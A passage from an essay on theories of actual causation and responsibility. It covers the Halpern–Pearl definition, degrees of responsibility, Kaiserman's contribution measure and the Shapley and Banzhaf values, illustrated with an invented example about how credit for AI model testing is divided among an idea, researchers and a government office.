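Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for question but hold certain facts fixed while asking it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, presents the third and simplest version of their definition. It begins with a list of variables and equations that describe how they depend on one another. For the rock that arrives late, the equations amount to this:

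- Suzy's rock hits the bottle if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits the bottle if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit it.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits it.

An event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, the event and the outcome both happened. Second, changing the event while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values would prevent the outcome. Third, the event includes nothing superfluous, so dropping a lit cigarette *and sneezing* is not a cause of a fire.

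If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and imagine that Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does, and no choice of facts to hold fixed will change that. To test Suzy's throw this way, we have to imagine Billy throwing accurately at an intact bottle and somehow not hitting it. This is strange, but it removes the backup's influence so we can see what Suzy's throw did. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) bases a more general definition on the same idea of keeping some features of a situation fixed.

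If the rocks hit the bottle at the same time, preventing both throws saves it, but preventing only one never does, whichever facts we hold fixed. Under the newer version of the definition, the pair of throws is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each throw part of a cause. Under the two earlier versions, each throw is a cause in its own right, because we can test Suzy's throw in a situation where Billy does not throw. Halpern sees it as an advantage that the newer version distinguishes two causes that were both needed from two that were each enough.

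Dyrkolbotn shows a weakness in the definition. Whether an act counts as part of a cause can depend on options nobody took, even when everyone's actions stay the same. If Julie could have given Bob no poison, changing her dose alone would have saved him, so Jane's half dose is not part of a cause. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, saving Bob would have required changing both doses, so Jane's is part of the cause.

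In a second problem, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the victim survives only because of the antidote, so all three versions of the definition make the bodyguard a cause of the survival. That seems wrong, because there would have been no danger without him. Yet the equations have the same form as those for the two assassins, where the definition seems right, with unpoisoned coffee as the backup that the bodyguard's action removes. To separate the two cases, Halpern adds judgements about which situations are normal.

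Halpern admits he knows no way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one. In practice, people test definitions against cases on which nearly everyone agrees. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), for instance, immediately rejects one candidate because it makes Billy's late throw a cause.

### Two histories with the same outcome table

The testing example could have unfolded in different ways. Here are two invented histories in which all three channels are present.

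In the first case, both campaigns succeed. The researchers persuade companies to promise to test their models as soon as a good method exists, and the government office separately issues a rule requiring the same thing. When the method appears in June 2023, the promise and the rule both take effect and testing begins. Gatto and Campbell describe this pattern in disease, where two sufficient sets of causes are completed at the same moment if the component they share arrives last.

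In the second history, the method already exists. The researchers persuade the companies in March 2023 to test their models. The office has been drafting a rule that would take effect in January 2024, but it abandons the draft in April because the companies have already agreed to test. The companies begin testing in June, and the office helps them improve the tests instead of finishing the rule, so the score still reaches 100.

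Both histories fit the same outcome table, so each cause has the same but-for impact on adoption in either history. Without the researchers, the office's rule leads to adoption at a score of 60. Without the office, the researchers' persuasion leads to adoption at 70. Without the method, the score is only 30.

Under the NESS test, the researchers and the office are both causes of adoption in the first history. In the second, only the researchers are, because the office's sufficient set required a rule to be in force and it never was. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives a similar answer. In the first history, each campaign is part of a cause. In the second, adoption depends on the researchers if we hold fixed that there was no rule.

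On Lewis's chain account, the researchers also count as a cause in the second history, but only because of when the office gave up. In May, the companies are preparing to carry out the agreement, which depends on the researchers. Adoption in June depends on the agreement because the office has already abandoned the draft rule. If the office had waited until July to abandon it, this would have been a case of late preemption and the chain would have broken. It seems unreasonable for the researchers' credit to depend on how quickly the office abandoned its draft.

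No formula based on the outcome table alone can distinguish these histories, because the table is the same for both. This applies to but-for impact, the Shapley value and any other such formula. In the yes/no version, people and institutions are also interchangeable, so a formula that treats all channels alike must give them equal credit. A formula that favoured people would not solve the problem. If we reversed the second history, so that the office's rule came into force first and the researchers cancelled their campaign, the yes/no table would be unchanged and the formula would still favour the researchers.

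We need facts about what happened between the causes and the outcome. Halpern points out that if a model of the bottle example includes only the two throws and the breaking, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, just as lightning and an arsonist's match do when either could have started a forest fire. *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper on the Halpern–Pearl definition, says that a model of preemption needs some variable that takes different values depending on which event was the actual cause. In the bottle example, that variable is whether Billy's rock hit the bottle, and in the testing example it is whether the rule came into force.

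Knowing which measures were in force is sometimes not enough. In the first history, a company's lawyers might have treated the rule as binding and ignored the earlier promise, like the soldiers who listened only to the major. A historian would also have to find out why the company acted.

### When the backup would have acted later

In the second history, removing the researchers would have delayed testing by seven months, from June 2023 to January 2024, when the office's rule would have taken effect. Their but-for impact is zero only if the outcome is whether companies *ever* adopted the measure.

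| Outcome in the second history | Impact of people | Impact of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt the measure at some point | 0 | 0 |
| Companies adopt it in 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| Companies adopt it in 2023, in the form that scores 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Months of testing by the end of 2024 | 7 | 0 |

If we specify the outcome by its date, the researchers have an impact of one. If we also specify its exact form, the office has an impact of one too, because the tests would have been less thorough without its help. In the first history, neither campaign affected the date, because the promise and the rule took effect at the same time.

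Epidemiologists have terms for this difference. Gatto and Campbell call a case of disease *etiologic* if the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. It is also an *excess* case if, without the exposure, the person would not have fallen ill by the end of the study. Whether a case is excess therefore depends on how long the study lasts. By analogy, the researchers' success is an excess case if an evaluator looks only at 2023, but not if the evaluator also includes 2024. A grant report and a later history could give different accounts of the researchers' but-for impact and both be correct.

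Gatto and Campbell warn that redundancy can make a real cause appear to have no effect, because epidemiological studies compare how many people have fallen ill by a certain date. A reviewer who counts the companies that had adopted testing by the end of 2024 could likewise conclude wrongly that the researchers had no effect. Recording the dates of adoption would help, but the reviewer would still need to estimate when the office would have acted.

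Adding detail to the outcome can also be a way of cheating because, as Wright and Puppe point out, it can turn anything into a cause. If a victim was wearing a hat, we could describe the injury as "an injury to a person wearing a hat", which would not have occurred without the hat. They make a similar complaint about describing a fire as "destruction by two fires", since we would already have to know that both fires were causes. *Causes and Explanations* offers this kind of description for the bottle, with separate outcomes for breaking because of Suzy's rock and breaking because of Billy's. Suzy's throw then passes the but-for test, but only because the description of the outcome already includes the cause.

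Lagnado and colleagues add that many details do not matter to anyone. If one marksman had not fired, the barrister would have died in a slightly different way, but the question was who caused his death. The seven months seem to matter, because companies may have released models in that period that would otherwise have gone untested. The difference between a voluntary agreement and a legal rule could also matter, if companies can drop the agreement more easily. We should include a detail because it affects how good or bad the outcome was, and preferably choose it before finding out who would benefit from including it. Even then, it's clearer to say that the researchers brought testing forward by seven months than that they were responsible for all the testing that followed.

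A cause can even delay the outcome it brings about. Wright and Puppe discuss a traveller in the desert whose enemy poisons his water. A second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Emptying the canteen caused his death, even if the poison would have killed him sooner. Similarly, suppose the office's rule would have taken effect in April 2023, but the office dropped it because the researchers had persuaded the companies to begin testing voluntarily in June. The researchers would have caused the testing that took place and delayed it by two months.

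## Degrees of responsibility for a single event

Several authors have built on tests such as NESS to grade the causes of an event as well as identify them. Their measures apply to events that either happen or do not, so they fit the yes/no version of the testing example.

### How close a cause came to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) starts with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Everyone who voted for him helped to cause the victory, but each seems less responsible for it than a supporter would be in a 6–5 win. The paper defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

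In the 6–5 win, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before one supporter could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

These degrees need not sum to 1, so they are not shares. They sum to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide. Lagnado and colleagues apply the measure to the London siege in which three police marksmen each fired a fatal shot. Each marksman has a degree of 1/3, while the barrister's decision to aim his gun at the police has a degree of 1, because nobody would have fired without it.

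In the testing example, adoption would have failed without the idea, so the idea has a degree of 1. Adoption would have depended on the researchers if the office had been absent. That is one change, so the researchers have a degree of 1/2. The office has a degree of 1/2 for the same reason. The but-for impacts were 1, 0 and 0, so this measure at least reflects the contributions of the researchers and the office.

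The measure gives a different result for failure. Suppose the method had existed but neither the researchers nor the office had acted. Either could have secured adoption alone, so each one's inaction has a degree of 1. When either group's action is enough, each group therefore has a degree of 1/2 if both act and 1 if neither does. Lagnado and colleagues describe the same pattern in team games where one player's success is enough to win.

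All this assumes that the promise and the rule took effect together. If the office abandoned its draft rule because the companies had already agreed to test, the office was not a cause of adoption and its degree is 0. The researchers' degree then depends on which situations we allow. If we hold fixed that no rule came into force, adoption depended on the researchers, and their degree is 1. But this requires imagining that the office dropped its draft for no reason. Chockler and Halpern let us exclude unreasonable situations, such as an accurate throw that misses an intact bottle. If we exclude the unexplained withdrawal, we have to imagine the office absent instead. That is one change, so the researchers' degree is 1/2.

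The degree of responsibility also depends on what we count as one change. If there had been two offices, each able to require testing by itself, the researchers' degree would have been 1/3. The number of testing offices a government has seems a poor reason to change our view of what the researchers did.

### Responsibility as it looked beforehand

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

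The same calculation works for credit. Suppose the researchers knew that the method existed but thought the office had a 50% chance of acting. Their degree of responsibility would be 1 if the office did not act and 1/2 if it did, so their expected degree would be 3/4. The expected degree seems more useful to a funder, who has to choose before finding out who else will act.

It also matters whether we use the beliefs a person had or the beliefs they should have had. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects is not to blame for a death if we judge him by what he believed, but a lawyer could argue that he should have checked. Similarly, a funder who never asked whether someone else was already running the same campaign might have expected their funding to make much more difference than was reasonable.

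### What the measure leaves out

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, though they might reasonably say that they were not solely responsible. The measure reflects how much backup a cause had but ignores how many other causes it needed.

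It also ignores the size of each contribution. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a degree of 1/2, and suggest adding weights so that the person with the larger load gets more. The 1/2 looks like a slip, because neither load would have broken the porch by itself. By their definition, each person was therefore decisive and has a degree of 1, with or without weights. The weights help when either load would have been enough. If the porch could hold only 50 pounds, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

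### Counting the combinations in which a cause is critical

In 2009, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a measure, based on the NESS test, whose shares do sum to 1. To calculate it, we list every combination of the causes' actual contributions that is sufficient for the outcome. A cause is critical in a combination if removing it alone would leave the rest insufficient. Its share is the number of combinations in which it is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all the causes.

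| Sufficient combination | Critical members |
|---|---|
| I + P | I and P |
| I + N | I and N |
| I + P + N | I |

The idea is critical three times, and the researchers and the office are critical once each, so their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power, is calculated in the same way.

Counting only minimal sufficient sets would bring back the split of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Braham and van Hees reject this because of cases like a committee with a chair and four other members, where a proposal passes if the chair or at least three of the others vote for it. All five vote in favour. The chair belongs to one minimal set, containing nobody else, while each of the others belongs to three. Counting minimal sets would give the chair 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, although the chair can do alone what takes three of them.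 Counting critical memberships instead gives the chair 11/23 and the others 3/23 each, which is much more sensible.

Shares that always sum to 1 can hide how much backup there was. Each channel's share is 1/3 both at a threshold of 30, where any two channels are enough for adoption, and at a threshold of 100, where all three are necessary. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each channel at 30 and 1 for each at 100.

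Braham and van Hees also noticed that mergers can change the shares of responsibility. Three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would have killed all the fish, so each firm's share is 1/3. If one firm then buys another and dumps both toxins itself, counting firms gives the two remaining firms half each, although the same toxins went into the river. Braham and van Hees therefore count actions and add up each firm's total, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. That works for toxins, but it is harder to count the actions in a research group's year of persuasion.

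Their measure also gives every combination equal weight, and it is not obvious why it should. The Shapley value also sums to 1 but weights the combinations differently.

### Contributing to a joint cause

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that *contributions* to causing something come in degrees, though causation itself does not. His analogy is two people who join hands around a tree. The one with longer arms contributes more to surrounding it, even though neither person surrounds it alone and it makes no sense to say that one surrounds it more than the other. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm can together cause a crash, with the drunkenness contributing more.

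Kaiserman measures a contribution by how close each cause came to being enough by itself. Take a group of causes that were jointly sufficient for an effect E, with no member redundant. The contribution of a member C is:

*P(E given C) ÷ the sum of P(E given each member of the group)*

The probabilities are objective chances, like a coin's 50% chance of landing heads, and they assume whatever background facts we are holding fixed.

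His main example is a company committee that votes unanimously not to replace some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the three other members have one each, so a majority is three of the five votes. No single person's vote made a difference, because the motion would have passed even if one of them had opposed it. Yet the chair seems to have contributed more than the others.

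Four groups had just enough support to pass the motion: the chair with any one of the other three members, and those three together. Kaiserman concludes that the committee caused the injury four times over. If each member had a 50% chance of supporting the motion, the chance of the injury was 87.5% given the chair's support and 62.5% given another member's. In each group that included the chair, the chair therefore contributed 0.875 ÷ (0.875 + 0.625), or about 0.58, and the other member about 0.42. In the group without the chair, each member contributed 1/3.

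In the testing example, suppose each channel has a 50% chance of being present. If the idea is present, the chance of adoption is 75%, because adoption then needs only the researchers or the office. If we know only that the researchers are present, the chance is 50%, because adoption then depends on whether the idea is present too. So when I + P causes adoption, the idea contributes 0.6 and the researchers 0.4. When I + N causes it, the idea again contributes 0.6 and the office 0.4.

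| Measure | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Kaiserman, for I + P | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Kaiserman, for I + N | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |

The idea scores highest on every measure, but its score ranges from one and a half to three times that of people. On Kaiserman's account, even the order depends on how likely the method was to exist. If that chance were 90%, the researchers' contribution to the causing by I + P would rise to about 0.55 and the idea's would fall to about 0.45. This makes some sense, because researchers who can count on having a method come closer to securing adoption by themselves. But we know that the method did exist, and historians could disagree indefinitely about how likely it had been.

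The numbers also depend on what we treat as background. Kaiserman accepts that the drunk driver's contribution shrinks if we count the tyres and the camber of the road as further causes of the crash.

He uses the account to argue for *partial liability*, under which a defendant should pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing helped cause it. American law often applies joint and several liability instead. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy throw rocks and break a bottle worth $100, and that Billy has no money. Under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. If it took both rocks to break the bottle and they contributed equally, she would owe only $50 under partial liability.

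Kaiserman defends this on the grounds that tort law exists to correct injustices one person has inflicted on another, not to spread the costs of harm or punish wrongdoers. This is an argument about fairness, so it doesn't answer the economists' complaint about weak incentives to prevent accidents.

### Is there a fixed amount of responsibility?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, as long as "fully" means that nothing reduces their responsibility and not that they acted alone. He rejected the idea, easily drawn from measures like these, that every outcome comes with a set amount of responsibility, so that more for one person means less for everyone else. Kaiserman later called this idea the *pie fallacy*. He and Zimmerman hold that a person's responsibility depends on that person, the outcome and the connection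 between them, and not on how responsible other people are.

The two disagree about what follows when an outcome needed more than one person. Suppose an assassin shoots someone dead. In a second case, two assassins fire at once, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. In a third, the victim is unusually tough, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

| Case | Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern's degree |
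|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | Full | Full | 1 |
| Two assassins, either bullet enough | Full | Full | 1/2 |
| Two assassins, both bullets necessary | Full | Partial | 1 |

Kaiserman thinks that a second fatal bullet does not reduce the first assassin's responsibility, because he did exactly what he would have done alone. But when both bullets were needed to kill the victim, each assassin only contributed to causing the death, so a larger contribution from one means a smaller one from the other. This holds even if the second gun fell off a shelf and fired by accident. The assassin's responsibility is limited by how much his own shot contributed, whether or not anyone else is to blame.

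Zimmerman objects that no cause is sufficient by itself. A lone assassin's bullet kills only if nothing blocks its path and the victim is not wearing a bulletproof vest, yet nobody thinks these conditions reduce the assassin's responsibility. Zimmerman sees no reason to treat a second assassin's bullet differently. Kaiserman replies that when we assign responsibility, we treat the absence of a vest as background but a second shot as a cause. That seems right about the assassins, but in the history of AI safety it will often be unclear whether something like a published method belongs in the background.

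Suppose the researchers and the office ran separate successful campaigns, and we treat the method as background. Each campaign was then enough for adoption, so on Kaiserman's view both groups can claim full responsibility without contradicting each other. If we count the method as a cause, neither it nor the researchers' campaign was enough by itself, so we can't credit adoption to either one alone.

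The objection does not show that Chockler and Halpern's measure is a mistake, because the degrees it assigns don't have to add up to a fixed total. In a 100–99 vote, for example, all hundred people on the winning side get the maximum degree. The objection does suggest that "responsibility" is too strong a name for what is being measured, since an assassin hardly becomes half as responsible for a killing because somebody else fired too. A prize or a grant budget, however, is a fixed amount, so anyone who has to divide one needs shares that add up to the whole, even if responsibility has no such limit.

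### How people assign responsibility

Lagnado and colleagues review an earlier experiment that tested whether people divide a fixed amount of blame. Four teammates, A, B, C and D, each had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. To win, the team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed. B was therefore a substitute for A, while C was a complement to A.

Participants read about teams that had lost and rated how much each player was to blame. They blamed A more when C was the only player who had succeeded than when B was. Three players failed in each case, so dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among them would have given A the same share both times. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts the difference. When only C succeeded, D's result is the only one that has to change before the outcome depends on A, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. When only B succeeded,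 the results of B, C and D all have to change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/4.

The researchers suspected that people also consider a player's criticality, meaning how important the player looked *before* the game. They then tested this in a new experiment with 40 online participants. Participants saw teams of different sizes with different rules for winning, and rated player A's responsibility for the result on a sliding scale from "not at all" to "very much", scored here from 0 to 100.

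When the rules stayed the same and A was always essential to winning, the ratings rose as A came closer to being decisive. They averaged 48 when two other results would have had to change for A to be decisive, 58 when one would, and 82 and 90 in two situations where A was already decisive. The researchers also compared losses in which A was equally far from being decisive but A's importance beforehand differed.

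| Other results that would have to change | A had a substitute | The team could not win without A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 54 |
| 1 | 25 | 66 |

A player's importance beforehand could even outweigh whether they were decisive. When all four players failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the opposite order, with 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Their measure alone correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings, and a model that also included criticality correlated at 0.90. The researchers could adjust an extra weight in the combined model to fit the ratings, which may explain part of the improvement, but the comparisons in the table do not depend on that weight.

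These were simple games with explicit rules, and the ratings show how people assign responsibility, which may not be how they should. Still, they suggest a bias to watch for in interviews about AI safety successes, where people may give extra credit to a researcher or office that everyone thought indispensable at the time, even if it later turned out that somebody else could have done the job.

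## The Shapley value: averaging over every order of arrival

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's result depends on what others do. According to Roth's *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, Shapley proposed it as a way to assign a number to the "value" of playing a game. In the games he considered, players can form groups, and each group can secure a known amount. In the testing example, the players are the three channels and the amounts are the scores in the outcome table.

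### The six orders

The Shapley value treats the channels as arriving one at a time and credits each with the points it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. If the idea comes first, it adds 10. If the researchers come next, they raise the score from 10 to 70, adding 60, and the office adds the last 30. The credits sum to 100 in any order, but each channel's credit varies a great deal from one order to another.

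| Order of arrival | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, P, N | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| I, N, P | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| P, I, N | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| P, N, I | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| N, I, P | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| N, P, I | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 35 | 20 |

The idea adds 70, its but-for impact, in the two orders where it arrives last, and 10, its solo effect, in the two where it arrives first. The orders are imaginary, so the average doesn't depend on whether the idea actually came years before the office.

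We can get the same result without listing orders. Write v(S) for the score of a combination S, |S| for the number of channels in it, and n for the number of channels altogether. The formula in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* then gives channel i the share

*φᵢ(v) = the sum, over every combination S containing i, of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]*

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the other members of S, and no others, arrive before i. The second is what i adds to them. With three channels, this proportion is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/3 when i arrives last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways i can arrive second. The idea therefore gets 10/3 + 50/6 + 60/6 + 70/3 = 45.

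Three channels need only eight scores. Ten causes would need 1,024, and would have over 3.6 million orders of arrival.

### How the rule divides interactions

The economist John Harsanyi gave his name to another way of breaking down an outcome table. A combination's Harsanyi dividend is the part of its score that no smaller combination within it explains. In the notation of Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, slightly adapted, it is

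*d(S) = the sum, over every combination T within S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)*

For a single channel, this is the channel's score on its own. For two or more channels, it is the interaction we used earlier to explain why the but-for impacts sum to 140. For all three, the formula gives 100 − (70 + 60 + 30) + (10 + 20 + 0) = −30.

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the channels in the combination.

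| Combination | Dividend | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| P | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| N | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| I + P | 40 | 20 | 20 | – |
| I + N | 50 | 25 | – | 25 |
| P + N | 10 | – | 5 | 5 |
| I + P + N | −30 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 35 | 20 |

This matches the average over orders because an interaction appears only when the last of its channels arrives, so each order gives the whole interaction to that channel. Over all six orders, each channel in an interaction arrives last equally often.

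Equal division avoids the double counting in but-for impacts, as do many other divisions. For example, crediting each channel with what it adds in the single order I, P, N gives 10, 60 and 30, which also sum to 100 but rank ideas last instead of first. The half-and-half split of each pair's interaction comes from the rule, not from the outcome table.

Belahcen and Mussard object to equal division because it ignores how an interaction builds up. They study computer models that score loan applications. In their example, an applicant has no checking account and a poor credit history, and changing both raises the score by more than the sum of the two separate changes. If this extra benefit begins only once the applicant has the account, they argue, the account deserves more than half of it. They therefore divide each change into small steps, apply the Shapley value to the steps, and add up the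 credit for each change's steps. On a German credit dataset, accounting for how the interactions built up altered the ranking of factors in 12.3% of cases.

We can try this on the 40 points that the idea and the researchers produce together. Suppose either half of the researchers, given the method, would have secured 30 of those points. Treating the two halves as separate players gives the idea 23.3 points and the researchers 16.7. The researchers get less than 20 because either half of the group could have secured most of the points without the other. However, the calculation needs a score for half a research group, which the outcome table does not contain. When each channel is either present or absent, Belahcen and Mussard's method gives the same equal split as Shapley's.

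A new collaborator can also change someone's share even if that person does nothing differently. Without the office, the idea and the researchers score 70, of which the idea gets 30 and the researchers get 40. When the office joins, the idea's share rises to 45, but the researchers' share falls to 35 because the office partly substitutes for them. The office would get 25 if it worked with the idea alone, and the researchers' arrival reduces that to 20, also a loss of 5. Under the Shapley value, any two channels always change each other's shares by the same amount.

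### Four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule satisfying four conditions, known as axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares sum to the whole outcome | Σφᵢ(v) = v(all channels) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable channels get equal shares | If v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S containing neither, φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Null player | A channel that never changes the outcome gets nothing | If v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, φᵢ(v) = 0 |
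| Additivity | Shares of two outcomes add up to the shares of their sum | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

Efficiency treats credit as a fixed amount, though Zimmerman and Kaiserman denied that responsibility is fixed in this way. It also divides all 100 points among the three channels, leaving none for luck or for anyone else. The number of points to divide depends on the baseline, which here is a score of 0.

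Under symmetry, shares depend only on the outcome table. If the researchers campaigned for ten years and an official signed one letter, they get equal shares as long as they are interchangeable in the table. Someone awarding a prize for dedication would have good reason to reject this rule.

Under the null player axiom, effort that would have made no difference in any combination gets no credit. No channel in the testing example is null, since even the office adds points once the idea exists.

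Additivity lets us divide credit for two outcomes separately and add the results. It rules out scaling down the but-for impacts of 70, 40 and 30 until they sum to 100, which gives 50, 28.6 and 21.4. The scaled figures satisfy the other three axioms here, but under this rule an evaluator could change an organisation's total credit by reporting on two projects together instead of separately. Additivity also means that if a historian is unsure which of two outcome tables is right and gives each a 50% chance, averaging the shares from the two tables gives the same answer as averaging the tables first.

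The axioms allow only one way to split the credit because any outcome table that starts at 0 is a sum of simpler tables, one for each dividend. The table for I + P, for example, has the value 40 when the idea and the researchers are both present and 0 otherwise. The office is a null player in that table, so it gets nothing. The idea and the researchers are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which efficiency requires to be 20 each. The same reasoning determines the shares in every other simple table, including the one with a dividend of −30. Additivity means that each player's total share is the sum of its shares in the simple tables, and this sum is its Shapley value.

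Additivity is about combining outcomes, not about when channels arrive, and it is the axiom people most often misdescribe. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay for the effective altruism movement (people trying to do the most good with limited money and time), presents it as "order indifference". But crediting the channels in the fixed order I, P, N satisfies additivity, efficiency and the null player axiom, even though the credit depends on the order we choose. It breaks only symmetry, because two interchangeable channels can get different amounts according to their places in the order. Any rule that uses only the outcome table ignores the actual dates, whether or not it is additive.

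The null player axiom does not follow from the other three, though Sempere suggests that it does. Giving every channel a third of the total satisfies those three even if one channel adds nothing. The confusion may come from older lists, such as the one in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, which have only three axioms because the first combines efficiency and the null player axiom.

Another possible objection is that additivity makes the credit for AI testing depend on how we would divide credit for unrelated outcomes. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) partly answers this by showing that the axioms need to hold only for a game's own subgames (the game restricted to some of its players) and for the sums and differences of those subgames. We can also replace additivity with the requirement that a channel's share depend only on what it adds to each combination. Together with efficiency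 and symmetry, this requirement gives the same rule.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value averages the same additions but gives equal weight to every combination of the other channels. The idea adds 10 alone, 50 to the researchers, 60 to the office and 70 to both, for an average of 47.5. The researchers get 37.5 and the office gets 22.5.

These sum to 107.5. The extra 7.5 points come entirely from the three-way interaction. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value gives each member of a pair half of their interaction, but it gives each channel only a quarter of the three-way interaction rather than a third. It therefore subtracts 22.5 points in total instead of the full 30.

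The Banzhaf value is what a channel would add on average if each of the others had an independent 50% chance of being present. The Shapley value is what it would add on average if every order of arrival were equally likely. A historian will rarely have evidence for either assumption, so the main reason to prefer the Shapley value here is that its shares sum to 100.

### Yes/no outcomes

Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the rule to voting in a 1954 paper, reprinted in Roth's collection *The Shapley Value*. For a yes/no outcome, each order has one pivotal member, whose arrival turns a no into a yes. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of orders in which that member is pivotal.

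In the testing example, with adoption at a score of 60, the idea is pivotal in the four orders where it arrives second or third. When it arrives first, whichever channel comes next is pivotal. The idea therefore gets a 2/3 share, and the researchers and the office get 1/6 each. Braham and van Hees's measure gave 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 because it counts every combination equally. The Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to the combination of all three channels, where only the idea is critical.

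Justifying the index poses a technical problem because two yes/no outcomes can add up to 2, which is not a yes/no outcome. Shapley asked whether axioms for yes/no games alone could support a value, and *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* showed that they could.

Additivity links these shares to the division of the full score. A score of 100 is the sum of 100 yes/no outcomes, each worth one point: whether the score reaches 1, whether it reaches 2, and so on. Points that need the same combinations form a band.

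| Points | Minimal sufficient sets | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | I; P | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 11–20 | P; I + N | 1.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 21–30 | I + P; I + N; P + N | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 31–60 | I + P; I + N | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 61–70 | I + P | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 71–100 | I + P + N | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 45 | 35 | 20 |

People's share of a yes/no outcome ranges from 1/6 to 2/3, depending on the threshold. The full score uses every threshold, so nobody has to choose one. The table also shows that half of the office's 20 points come from the most thorough testing, which requires all three channels.

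### Newton, Leibniz and seven job applicants

Sempere recommends the Shapley value to people who want to measure the good they do, and also claims that they should try to maximise it. The case for using it to divide credit rests largely on examples where but-for impact gives strange results.

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so each has a but-for impact of 0. Scaling these impacts cannot make them add up to the value of calculus, because any multiple of 0 is still 0. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

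The Shapley value can also divide responsibility for harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, assumed to be 10 million units. None of the ten has any but-for impact, because the other nine would have released the model anyway, but under the Shapley value each is responsible for 1 million units.

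In another example, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccination and reaches 30% of its population. A charity then sends reminders, raising the figure to 35%. If we credit each party with what it added on arrival, the charity gets 5 percentage points. If the charity had been ready to send reminders before there were any clinics, the government would get all 35. The Shapley value is 32.5 points for the government and 2.5 for the charity in either case.

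The example closest to AI safety careers concerns hiring. An organisation creates a job in which any of seven qualified applicants would produce 100 units of value, and all of them would otherwise be idle. The organisation's but-for impact is 100 and each applicant's is 0.

The Shapley value is the average amount each of the eight adds when they arrive in a random order. The organisation adds 100 unless it arrives first, which happens one time in eight, so its share is 87.5. An applicant adds 100 only when arriving second, just after the organisation, which has a probability of 1/8 × 1/7, so each applicant gets about 1.79. (The essay's figures, 85.71 and 2.38, are for six applicants.) With n applicants, the organisation's share is n/(n + 1) of the total, so one organisation and one applicant would get half each.

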